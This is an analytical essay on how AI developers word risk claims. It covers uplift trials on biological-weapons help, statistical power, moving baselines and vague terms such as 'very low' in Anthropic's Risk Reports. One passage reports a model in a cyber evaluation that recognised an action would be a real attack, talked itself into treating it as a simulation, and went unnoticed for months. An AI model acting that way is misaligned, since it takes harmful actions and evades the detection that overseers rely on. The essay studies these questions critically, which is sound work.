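"The internet" has the same weakness when a trial uses it as a baseline, because it includes whatever people have published by the day of the test. That now includes AI models anyone can download. If a developer reran the Opus 4 trial today with the same instructions, the control group might do better than it did in 2025, which would lower the measured uplift even if the model helped just as much. To make the two trials comparable, the developer would have to specify which websites and tools the control group could use.

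### When the baseline moves with each release

Suppose a developer releases ten models, and each makes beginners 1.2 times as likely to succeed at some dangerous task as the model before it did. The developer has promised stricter safeguards for any model that makes success at least 1.5 times as likely as its predecessor did, so none of the ten triggers them. But over ten releases, the increases multiply to about 6.2 (1.2¹⁰). If 10% of beginners succeeded before the first release, about 62% succeed after the tenth.

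A fixed baseline would have revealed the cumulative increase. If the developer had promised stricter safeguards at five times the original success rate, the ninth model would have triggered them, since 1.2⁹ is about 5.2. The gains also grow in percentage points, from two for the first model to about ten for the tenth, although the developer can truthfully describe both as an increase of a fifth.

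The same thing can happen when developers use their competitors' models as the baseline. If two companies take turns releasing the ten models, and each compares its new model with the other's latest, neither ever reports a gain of more than a fifth, and each can correctly say that most of the danger already existed. Beginners can therefore become six times as likely to succeed as they were before the first release without either company lying or breaking its own rules.

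A reader can't always calculate the total gain by multiplying the reported gains together. The calculation works only if the actor, task, measure and state of the model stay the same throughout. Developers break this condition when they replace saturated tests. If a developer keeps a saturated test, a series of small gains may mean only that scores are already near the maximum.

SecureBio's test results for GPT-6.2 Astra look very different depending on the baseline. The model scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about laboratory problems. That is about 1.05 times the score of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's earlier flagship (a gain of roughly three percentage points), and about 2.8 times the human expert baseline of 21.6%. These are the model's own scores, and they don't measure how well a person does with its help. A developer could cite the same test to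 support "little change" or "far above the experts", so it is useful that SecureBio's report gives both comparisons.

There is still a good case for a moving baseline. A developer deciding whether to release its tenth model has to ask what the release would change, given that the other nine are already out. If anybody can use the ninth model, withholding the tenth will keep beginners' success rate at about 52% instead of 62%, but won't return it to the original 10%. Comparing the tenth model with the tools of 2021 would attribute to it the effects of all its predecessors. A fixed baseline also becomes less informative over time, because once every new model is far more helpful than the tools of 2021, crossing the threshold no longer distinguishes a dangerous release from a routine one.

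The argument that a model is no more helpful than earlier ones is strongest when somebody else made the earlier models and they can't be recalled, for example because people have downloaded copies. It is weaker when a developer compares a model with its own previous one, which it could withdraw or protect with better safeguards. The comparison also doesn't show whether releasing the previous model was acceptable. A developer that relies on "no more helpful than our last model" therefore also has to report the last model's uplift over a fixed baseline, measured on the same people and the same task.

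## Significant: why a null result does not show a small effect

"No significant uplift" can be unclear even after a developer fills in all five blanks, because "significant" has three meanings. In statistics, a difference is significant if chance alone would rarely produce one as large. In everyday English, it is significant if it is large enough to matter. In a safety framework, uplift is significant if it is large enough to trigger a policy. For example, Anthropic promises stricter safeguards for models that can "significantly help" people make weapons.

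Suppose 2 of 50 swimmers got a rash with a pool's old cleaning chemical, and 5 of 50 get one with the new chemical. If the chemical made no difference and seven of these 100 people were going to get a rash anyway, there would be a 22% chance that five or more of them were in the new group. This figure is called the p-value. Statisticians usually call a result statistically significant only if the p-value is below 5%, so this increase isn't statistically significant. But if the new chemical does raise the rate from 4% to 10%, a pool with 2,000 swimmers a week will have 120 extra rashes a week. Even at that rate, the pool would stay open, because the council closes a pool only when more than 15% of swimmers get a rash.

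The manager can truthfully put up a notice saying there has been "no significant increase in rashes". He means that the p-value was above 5%, or perhaps that the council has no reason to close the pool. Most swimmers will take it to mean that the new chemical is no worse than the old one, which he doesn't know.

A statistically significant result does not show a large effect either. If the pool had tested each chemical on 500,000 people, a rise from 4% to 4.1% would have been statistically significant but too small to matter to most swimmers.

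### How RAND and OpenAI worded their null results

In January 2024 two organisations published null results (results that weren't statistically significant) on whether chatbots help people plan biological attacks. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), from the American research organisation RAND, compared attack plans by 12 teams of three people, who had seven weeks and up to 80 hours each. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two chatbots from the summer of 2023. Experts scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

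Teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30 and teams without one averaged 3.52. The p-value was 0.64, so a gap this wide could easily have arisen by chance. A null result could also have arisen by chance even if the chatbots were useful. The published scores imply a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 0.8. One of the chatbots also refused many detailed questions, so its users' scores are a poor guide to what it could do without safeguards.

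The wording became stronger as the result reached wider audiences, until a comparison of twelve teams' scores had become a claim about the risk to the world. Mouton and colleagues reported "no statistically significant difference" between the plans, which is correct, but they also concluded that planning such an attack lay beyond the models' "capability frontier". According to RAND's abstract, the models "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack. In a newsletter for policymakers, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), RAND described them as "not capable of helping to facilitate" one. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quotes RAND as concluding that these models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by anyone other than a state.

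Mouton and colleagues warned that a null result could arise even if the models were dangerous, for example because the participants lacked the expertise of real attackers. They also said they hadn't measured how far the models were from being useful. Nearly two years later, RAND published Brent and McKelvey's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), which reaches the opposite conclusion about newer models and criticises flawed assessments that create a false sense of security. The 2024 result may still have been right about the models of 2023, but a policymaker who had read only that they were "not capable" would not have known how soon that might change.

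The other null result came from OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind ChatGPT.) OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. Half of each group could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet. The biologists' version of GPT-4 didn't refuse dangerous questions. Each person answered questions about five stages of making and using a biological weapon, and experts marked the answers out of 10. With GPT-4, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher among the biologists and 0.25 points higher among the students, but neither increase was statistically significant.

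OpenAI summarised this as "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. "At most" implies an upper limit, but 0.88 was OpenAI's best estimate for the biologists, and the true effect could have been larger. OpenAI acknowledged that with so few participants it could detect only very large effects, and that it didn't know how large an increase would be dangerous. It wanted the test as a "tripwire" that would signal the need for caution, but hadn't decided what result should trigger it. So the study couldn't support "no significant uplift" in the policy sense either.

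### The dispute over OpenAI's statistics

A researcher who runs ten independent tests at the 5% level has a 40% chance of at least one false positive when there is no real effect. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the ten must reach 0.5%. OpenAI used the correction because it compared several kinds of score on several tasks. It admitted in a footnote that if it had tested only total accuracy, and so needed no correction, the difference would have been statistically significant.

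The psychologist Gary Marcus argued that OpenAI shouldn't have used the correction at all. In his view, the study had one obvious question, whether GPT-4 made people more accurate, and needed only one test to answer it. He also pointed out that a null result can't prove there is no effect, especially with only 25 people in each group.

Marcus is right that the correction was a poor basis for reassurance. It makes false alarms rarer but real effects easier to miss, and OpenAI itself wrote that missing a danger could be much worse than a false alarm. But some of his own evidence is weak. He noted that on one task 4 of 25 biologists with GPT-4 reached the score OpenAI treated as concerning, compared with 1 of 25 without it, and suggested that GPT-4 made experts four times as likely to succeed. If GPT-4 made no difference, there would still be about a 17% chance of a gap at least that large in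 its favour. The results favoured GPT-4 on all five tasks, which he compared to five coin flips all coming up tails, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same people did all five tasks, so a few unusually good biologists in the GPT-4 group could have raised the results on every one.

The best way to avoid this dispute is to name one main test before collecting the data. Marcus recommended that OpenAI do this in a larger follow-up.

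Walsh thought that the differences in both studies could have been statistically significant with many more participants. The two results would then have had opposite implications. RAND's teams did slightly worse with a chatbot, so the same gap in a huge study would have shown that the chatbots made plans worse.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) reviewed both studies and reported that neither had found statistically significant uplift. It concluded that the information people can get from current public models "does not meaningfully increase the risk" of an attack. The paper had other reasons to doubt the danger, such as the difficulty of getting materials and doing the laboratory work. But neither study was large enough to justify going from "no statistically significant uplift" to "no meaningful increase in risk".

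### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published test of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory biology, a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Of these, 77 could use AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 could use only the internet. The models ran without the automatic filters that block dangerous requests.

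Participants worked alone in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their tasks used harmless materials but resembled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had no instructions and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Before the trial began, the researchers chose as their main measure the number of people who completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus.

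Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). People with AI models were 0.79 times as likely to succeed as people without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The p-value was 0.759.

The other results were more favourable to the models. In growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). But among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference (p = 0.025). The share of people who reached each step was also higher in the AI group for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. The results for these steps aren't independent, because somebody who gets stuck early also misses every later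 step.

After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit is the same as the one for the three core tasks, but the two intervals measure different things.) They also estimated an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. If the uncertainty is roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the same interval implies about a 13% chance that AI more than doubles the success rate. Someone told only that there was "no significant difference" would probably guess lower for both probabilities.

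This trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't make beginners three or more times as likely to complete the core tasks, but it isn't good evidence against a doubling. Hong and colleagues write in their abstract that the models "did not substantially increase" the number of beginners who completed complex procedures, but most people would call a doubling substantial. They are more careful in their discussion, where they say the trial was too small to detect significant effects.

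The trial also doesn't show how much AI would help a trained biologist, or a beginner with a newer model. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the "worst-case frontier risk".

### How large an effect could the trial have missed?

A study's statistical power is the probability that it will find a significant difference if there is a real effect of a given size. Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power. They expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, and calculated that about 75 people per group would be enough to detect that difference. They recruited that many, but the tasks were much harder than expected.

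The approximate number of people needed in each group is

*n* = (*a* + *b*)² × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*q* − *p*)²

where *p* and *q* are again the success rates without and with the model. The numbers *a* and *b* depend on how strict the test is and how much power the researchers want. For a standard two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, they are 1.96 and 0.84. If 6% succeed without the model and 21% succeed with it, *n* comes to about 78. A trial with 76 people per group therefore has 80% power only if the model raises the success rate to about 21%, or three and a half times the original rate.

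Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement. This reduces *a* to 1.64, so a rise to about 19% is enough. Their exact test, which suits small counts, would require a slightly larger rise than this approximation gives.

If a model doubled the success rate from 6% to 12%, a one-sided test on 76 people per group would have about 36% power. Hong and colleagues calculated the same power for an effect of nearly the same size. So even if AI doubled beginners' chances of success, nearly two out of three trials like this one would find no significant difference.

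Smaller trials have even less power, so a developer that hoped for a null result could improve its chances by recruiting fewer people. There is no sign that any developer has done this, and OpenAI had a good reason to keep its 2024 study small, because every participant learned something about making biological weapons. But "no significant uplift" is still a seriously flawed safety claim, because weaker evidence makes that result more likely.

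### Testing whether an effect is small

Medical researchers have a better method for showing that a difference is small. A cheaper drug doesn't have to outperform the usual one, but doctors need to know that it isn't much worse. To check this, researchers run a non-inferiority trial. They first choose a margin, the largest loss of benefit they would accept, and then test whether the data exclude a loss that large. An equivalence test also checks that the new drug isn't much better.

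A developer needs the one-directional test because the concern is whether a model makes people better at something dangerous. The developer would choose the smallest uplift that would concern it, then assume the uplift was at least that large unless the data showed otherwise. A trial with too few participants would not disprove that assumption, so the developer would no longer benefit from running one.

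Suppose 6% of beginners succeed without a model, and the developer wants to exclude a doubling, which it defines as a rise of six percentage points. If the model has no effect at all, the number of people needed in each group is

*n* = (*a* + *b*)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

where *m* is the margin. With a one-sided test at the 5% level and 80% power, this is 6.18 × 2 × 0.06 × 0.94 / 0.06², or about 194. The trial would therefore need about 388 people, more than two and a half times as many as Hong and colleagues had. If each of them spent as long in the laboratory, they would work for about 60,000 hours in total.

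A trial with 194 people per group is large enough only because the margin is fixed at six points. If the developer instead defines a doubling as twice the internet group's success rate, whatever that rate turns out to be, the trial needs about 400 people per group, because it can only estimate that rate. If the true rate is 4%, a model that adds four points doubles it, and a trial that excludes a six-point rise hasn't excluded a four-point one.

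The results from Hong and colleagues show how much the definition matters. With 4 successes out of 77 and 5 out of 76, a one-sided test at the 5% level just excludes a rise of six points. The same test doesn't exclude a doubling of the rate, because the upper limit for the ratio is about 2.2. A developer that chose its margin after seeing these numbers could therefore choose whether to claim it had ruled out a doubling. Excluding a six-point rise also took some luck, because a trial of this size would have slightly less than an even chance of doing so if the true rate were 6% in both groups.

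The rarer success is, the larger the trial has to be. If only 1% of people succeed without the model, a trial needs about 1,220 people per group to rule out a rise of one percentage point. Many tasks that worry developers most are probably at least that hard, so a direct trial of the whole task will often be impractical. Researchers can learn more from each participant by testing separate steps, as Hong and colleagues did, but they also need an argument that connects the steps to the final result.

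No trial can exclude every tiny effect, so the developer also has to choose a margin, meaning how much uplift it is prepared to miss. Marcus argued that even a tiny effect could be disastrous in this field. If 50 people attempt an attack, a rise of six percentage points means three more successes, which may be far too many. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that it was "not yet clear" how much extra access to information would be dangerous, which is a good reason to ask experts and the public before choosing a margin. A developer that hasn't chosen one can't say that its trial showed the uplift was too small to matter.

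A non-inferiority test doesn't fix a badly designed trial, and can make the result more misleading. If participants ignore the model, or if it refuses their questions, the two groups will perform about equally well. RAND could have repeated its study with a thousand teams and ruled out even a small effect, but it would have learned little about what the chatbot that kept refusing to answer could do without its safeguards.

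### Combining trials with other evidence

Developers can object that they never rely on one trial. Anthropic, for example, also considers automated tests and outside experts' findings before it decides. This is sensible, and other evidence can make a small effect much more likely than a null trial alone would. But how much several weak results add depends on how the developer combines them and whether they share the same flaws.

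Combining trials helps most when they measure the same thing and their errors are independent. Suppose a model doubles beginners' success rate from 6% to 12%, and three teams each test it on 76 people per group. Each team has about a 64% chance of finding no significant difference, so there is a 70% chance that at least two of the three will find none. A developer that only counts null results will probably conclude that the model doesn't help. If it combines the data and runs one one-sided test on all 228 people per group, it has about a 73% chance of detecting the increase.

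Combining trials doesn't correct a flaw they all share. Suppose a model would double the success rate of people who know how to use it, but the participants in every trial are so bad at prompting that the model makes them only 1.2 times as likely to succeed. As the developer adds trials, the confidence interval will narrow around 1.2 until it excludes 2.

Some of the published studies may share flaws because the same contractor worked on them. Peppin and colleagues compared four studies of AI and attack planning, including RAND's and OpenAI's, and found that three involved Gryphon Scientific. In OpenAI's study, Gryphon wrote the tasks and the marking scheme. Deloitte, which graded the plans in Anthropic's Opus 4 trial, had bought Gryphon in 2024. If Gryphon misjudged what makes a plan dangerous, several of these studies could have the same error, though none of this shows that they were wrong.

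Different kinds of evidence are less likely to share a flaw. Automated tests can measure what a model knows without depending on a beginner to ask the right questions, and a laboratory trial can measure practical skills that a written test misses. When the two disagree, the developer has to explain why. Models had done very well on written biology tests before Hong and colleagues' trial, but in the trial they gave beginners no clear advantage on the core tasks. Hong and colleagues suggest that the written tests may overestimate how much AI helps untrained beginners, and that their own trial may underestimate how much it would help people who are better at using it. If so, a developer has to say which people its claim is about, because averaging the two results would not resolve the disagreement.

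## Tolerable: what "low" and "very low" risk leave open

A tolerability level limits the risk as a whole, whereas a margin for uplift limits how much a model may help people with one task. AI developers usually express the overall risk in words, such as "low" or "very low". Neither term specifies how likely a catastrophe is, over what period, or how likely it would have to become before the developer stopped, although "very low" sounds stricter.

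### Limits with numbers

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates risks at work, set out its limits in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). As a guideline, it treats a worker's risk of death as intolerable above 1 in 1,000 a year. For members of the public, who have the risk imposed on them, the limit is 1 in 10,000. Below 1 in 1,000,000 a year, which HSE describes as a very low level of risk, it doesn't usually ask for further action. Between these levels, the owner of the risk must reduce it to as low as reasonably practicable.

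These limits apply to one person's risk of death, so a disaster that would kill many people at once can still fall within them. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year and would kill 10 million of the world's 8 billion people at random. Each person's risk is only 1 in 80,000 a year, which is within the limit for the public. HSE therefore has a separate guideline for large industrial sites, under which an accident that kills 50 or more people should have no more than a 1 in 5,000 chance of happening each year. The catastrophe in this example is 50 times as likely as that guideline allows, and it would kill 200,000 times as many people as the guideline's threshold of 50.

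American and European aviation regulators require any failure that would normally destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which they define as about one in a billion per hour of flight. The figure came from accident records. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which allowed one such accident per ten million hours. They assumed that an aircraft had about a hundred possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them. The hundred was a convenient guess, but a designer who calculates one failure per hundred million hours can still tell that the design doesn't meet the requirement.

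### The verdicts of February 2026

Anthropic gave a verdict on each of four dangers in its February 2026 Risk Report, and described separately how bad each could be:

| Danger | Verdict | Possible harm, as Anthropic describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models | "Very low but not negligible" | Makes a later global catastrophe more likely, for example by half or more |
| Automated research | "Very low" | Could be a multiple of what is at stake in the other three |
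| Known chemical and biological weapons | "Very low but not negligible" | Comparable to the most damaging pandemics |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" | Far beyond Covid-19 |

"Very low" could describe either the probability of a catastrophe or the probability and the harm combined. If it describes only the probability, two dangers with the same rating could differ greatly in expected harm. Automated research has the lowest rating of the four dangers but may have the highest stakes, so if the rating combines probability and harm, its probability would have to be lower still.

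Anthropic doesn't consistently distinguish "low" from "very low" either. Within five pages on automated research, it calls the risk "low", then "very low", then refers to its "case for low risk". Directly below the table, it writes that risks are "low for each" of the four dangers, although it has just rated three of them "very low". The inconsistency matters because six months later Anthropic announced a change from one term to the other as a change in its assessment.

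An earlier explanation of the phrase replaced one undefined term with another. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) quotes Anthropic as arguing that the risk was very low but not negligible in the sense that its models "do not pose a significant risk".

### How far readers disagree about "very unlikely"

In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, then asked his colleagues what odds they had meant by those words. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, he recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964).

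Some organisations have since defined their terms. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "very unlikely" for a probability of up to 10%, while a 2015 directive for American intelligence analysts uses it for 5% to 20%. An event with a 15% chance is therefore "very unlikely" under the directive but only "unlikely" on the IPCC's scale.

Readers don't always follow a published scale for probability words. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) showed people sentences from the IPCC's reports and asked what probabilities the authors meant. Even people who had the IPCC's scale in front of them tended to give figures closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numbers next to the words brought answers closer to the intended range, and a later study in 24 countries had similar results.

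Neither scale was designed for rare catastrophes. The IPCC's lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers 0% to 1%, so it applies to both a 1 in 200 chance and a 1 in a billion chance. The intelligence scale's lowest band is 1% to 5%.

Vague words are also hard to combine. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic claims that unknown, severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour broadly is "very unlikely", and that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". A reader who used the intelligence scale would take "very unlikely" as 5% to 20% and "likely" as 55% to 80%. The chance that such misalignment exists and the safeguards fail to contain it would then be between 1% (5% × 20%) and 9% (20% × 45%). Anthropic presumably means a much smaller chance, since it calls the overall risk "low", but readers can't work out how small.

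### From 10 expected deaths to 100,000

The February report cites estimates that Covid-19 caused 7 to 13 million excess deaths and that it cost the United States about $16 trillion. For a catastrophe that would kill 10 million people and do $16 trillion of damage, the expected harm depends on what "very low" means:

| If "very low" means, per year | Expected deaths per year | Expected damage per year |
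|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | $160 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | $1.6 billion |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | $16 million |

At 1 in 100, a safeguard that halved the risk would prevent $80 billion of expected damage a year, so it would be worth buying even if it cost more than most companies earn. At 1 in 1,000,000 it would prevent $8 million, which might pay for a small team of engineers. (Both figures leave out the value of the lives saved.)

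The same uncertainty affects Anthropic's broader conclusion. After stating that the risks are low, Anthropic writes that its development and deployment of AI so far "pass a societal cost-benefit test", because they keep the company in a position to do potentially beneficial things, such as showing that risk-reducing practices are practical and informing the public about AI. Such benefits could easily outweigh 10 expected deaths a year, but it is much less obvious that they could outweigh 100,000. Readers can't check the conclusion without knowing roughly which figure Anthropic has in mind.

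HSE's approach is also stricter than a cost-benefit test. It sets a ceiling on risk that ordinary benefits can't justify exceeding, and it requires further reductions below the ceiling whenever they are reasonably practicable. A company can pass a cost-benefit test without making an easy improvement. For eleven months, a setting meant for internal use switched off Anthropic's bioweapon filters for about 50,000 contractors, according to The Next Web. Restoring the filters would presumably have taken little effort compared with the harm they were meant to prevent, so an engineer would count the gap as a failure even if the total risk had stayed low.

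### Marginal and absolute risk

Anthropic calls the risk its own models add "marginal", and the risk from an industry made up entirely of developers like itself "absolute". Suppose six companies offer equally capable models that together raise the chance of a successful biological attack by two percentage points a year. If one company withdraws its model, the attacker uses another. Each company can therefore correctly say that its marginal risk is close to zero, while the absolute risk is two percentage points a year. A company's marginal risk can even fall because a competitor is more careless. If a seventh company releases an equally capable model with no safeguards, the other six add less risk than before, even though the total risk has risen.

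For three of the four dangers (sabotage, automated research and known weapons), Anthropic repeats the same paragraph, which gives one verdict for both marginal risk and the industry's total risk. This is more demanding than a claim about marginal risk alone, and it prevents the company from excusing itself by pointing to its competitors. But the two quantities are rarely equal. If six similar developers each had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe through sabotage, the industry's total risk would be about six times as high. "Very low" can describe both figures only because nobody has defined its upper limit.

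The distinction also matters for what a company promises to do. Anthropic's policy lists the measures the company plans to take itself and, separately, those it recommends for the whole industry. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the recommendations are supposed to describe what would keep the world safe if everyone followed them. A developer that does less than it recommends is therefore doing too little by its own standard, even if its marginal risk is low.

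### How "very low" became "low"

Anthropic's rating for misalignment risk rose in two steps. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model than the one in the February report, rated the risk "Very low, but higher than" for earlier models. The label stayed the same although the risk had risen, so "very low" evidently covers a range. In August the rating became "low".

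Anthropic's stated reason was the incidents in cyber evaluations, which The Next Web links to a wider series at OpenAI and Anthropic. In one Anthropic incident, Mythos 5 recognised that publishing a certain software package would be a real attack if its environment were real, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. According to a letter from US Rep. Casar's office, Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began checking its records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

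The delay matters because Anthropic's February argument relied heavily on detection. The company expected that catching even a small share of sabotage attempts would usually be enough, since it would then search for the rest. The incidents show that serious misbehaviour could go unnoticed for months, though they don't refute the argument, because they happened during tests and weren't deliberate sabotage.

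Anthropic wrote that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low", and that it had raised the rating because of uncertainty. These statements are consistent. Suppose a company argues that the yearly risk is 1 in 100,000, but there is a 10% chance that the argument is wrong and the true figure is 1 in 100. The overall probability is then 0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 1 in 1,000, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. If an incident makes that possibility more likely, the company should raise its estimate even if it can't find a flaw in any step.

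The decision was "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides, according to a Claude model that Anthropic had review the draft. Without numbers, outsiders can't tell what they were arguing about. Some may have thought the risk had risen a hundredfold, and others that it had risen by a tenth and crossed a line.

Anthropic similarly revised its February verdict on known weapons because of the gap in the contractors' filters. It searched the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse, and it thought the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk. It changed the verdict anyway, partly because the discovery suggested "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". These revisions are evidence that Anthropic changes its ratings in response to bad news, but nobody outside the company could have predicted which news would change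 them.

The rating for automated research may have changed too. The stockbroker Webull, which carried a Benzinga news article on the August report, gives it as "low". Anthropic had called the same risk both "low" and "very low" in February, so readers can't tell from the word alone whether it rose.

### What the law counts as catastrophic

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets numerical thresholds for the size of a catastrophe. It covers a single incident in which an AI model contributes materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must contribute in one of several ways, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. But the law describes the required probability only as a "foreseeable and material risk".

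In its Risk Reports, Anthropic deliberately gives "catastrophic risk" its "plain meaning", with examples such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and it addresses SB 53's different definition in separate documents. An attack that killed 60 people would count as a catastrophe under California's definition but might not under Anthropic's. Smaller disasters are usually more common than larger ones, so the risk could be "very low" by Anthropic's definition and considerably higher by California's.

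SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although it protects reasonable statements made in good faith. A regulator would find it hard to prove that "very low" was false, because it would first have to establish what the phrase meant. A developer that published a probability would be easier to hold to account, which gives it a reason not to publish one.

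The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, deals with acceptability more directly. Signatories agree to decide in advance how they will judge whether each serious risk is acceptable. They must define measurable tiers of risk based at least on what a model can do, include at least one tier that the model hasn't reached, and leave a safety margin. But each developer chooses its own tiers and can estimate risk in words or numbers. A company could satisfy the requirement for measurable tiers with a test score without saying how much harm it would tolerate.

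### Would the numbers be invented?

Developers can object that there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a probability. Anthropic writes that the probabilities for automated research are difficult to assess and that its staff "do not have consensus on a specific likelihood". A figure such as 1 in 40,000 would suggest more precision than anyone has, and journalists would quote it without the warnings.

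Aviation gives this objection some support. A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need more than 300 years to complete a billion hours, so engineers can't directly measure the failure rate they promise. They calculate it from the measured failure rates of parts. They don't do this for software, because they can't reliably estimate how many errors remain in a program or when one will matter. A frontier model is more like software than like a mechanical part. For aviation software, regulators instead demand more rigorous development and checking when failure would be more dangerous.

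Even so, researchers have produced numbers for some AI risks. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models could match a team of top virologists on a difficult test. With stronger safeguards, including mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, the estimate fell to 0.4%.

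These are opinions, and most of the experts were badly wrong in expecting models to reach that level on the virology test only after 2030. A model had already done so by the time the institute published the study. People could discover this mistake because the experts had given dates. Their estimates are also precise enough to be useful. The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% implies at least 1,200 extra expected deaths a year, and the last figure suggests that safeguards could prevent most of them.

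*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), by the French non-profit SaferAI, presents nine models of cyber attack. Each separates the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success at each step and the damage they do. Experts, some of them AI models, estimate how AI changes each of these, and a computer combines the estimates thousands of times to produce a range of outcomes. Using AI models as experts is a weakness, and getting from a test score to real damage takes a lot of judgement. But a critic who thinks the number of attackers is wrong can replace it and see how much the result changes. Cyber attacks are also common enough to provide data for some of the inputs, which isn't true of AI sabotage.

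The objection therefore works against single precise figures, especially for misalignment, but not against ranges. Anyone who calls a risk "very low" already has some range in mind, since they would presumably withdraw the phrase if the probability were 1 in 3. If staff disagree, the company can publish the spread of their estimates. Anthropic did this in the same report for a different question. It asked 16 technical staff how much Claude had increased their productivity, and published the range of their answers, from 30% to 700%, and the median of 100%.

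## Claims about biological and chemical weapons

In spring 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each reported that a new model fell short of a dangerous level of biological ability. OpenAI wrote in its report on o3 that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. Google DeepMind wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet "consistently or completely" enable progress through key bottleneck stages. Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 4 "remained below the thresholds of concern".

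OpenAI's claim is the most specific, because it names an actor (novices) and a task (creating known biological threats). OpenAI didn't specify how much help is meaningful or how far below the threshold "on the cusp" is. It reported the results of four biology tests. It described one as close to saturation, and o3 matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI didn't explain why a model with those scores couldn't already help a novice.

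Google DeepMind's sentence doesn't specify an actor or a baseline, and its threshold is extremely high. If a project had five independent stages and the model got people through each one 80% of the time, about a third of them (0.8⁵) would finish the project. The sentence would arguably still be true, because the model would sometimes fail.

Anthropic's claim depends on its thresholds of concern. The company published thresholds for many of its tests, but mostly didn't explain what they meant or which tests it based its conclusion on. It said several times that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4, released the same day. This comparison offers little reassurance, because Anthropic couldn't rule out that Opus 4 was dangerous.

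Zach Stein-Perlman, who grades AI companies on his website AI Lab Watch, argued in June 2025 that the reports mostly didn't support their verdicts. The companies usually hadn't explained why strong scores indicated safety, or which results would have changed their minds. He repeated the criticism that August in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025), writing that the companies "certainly didn't show" that these models lacked dangerous abilities.

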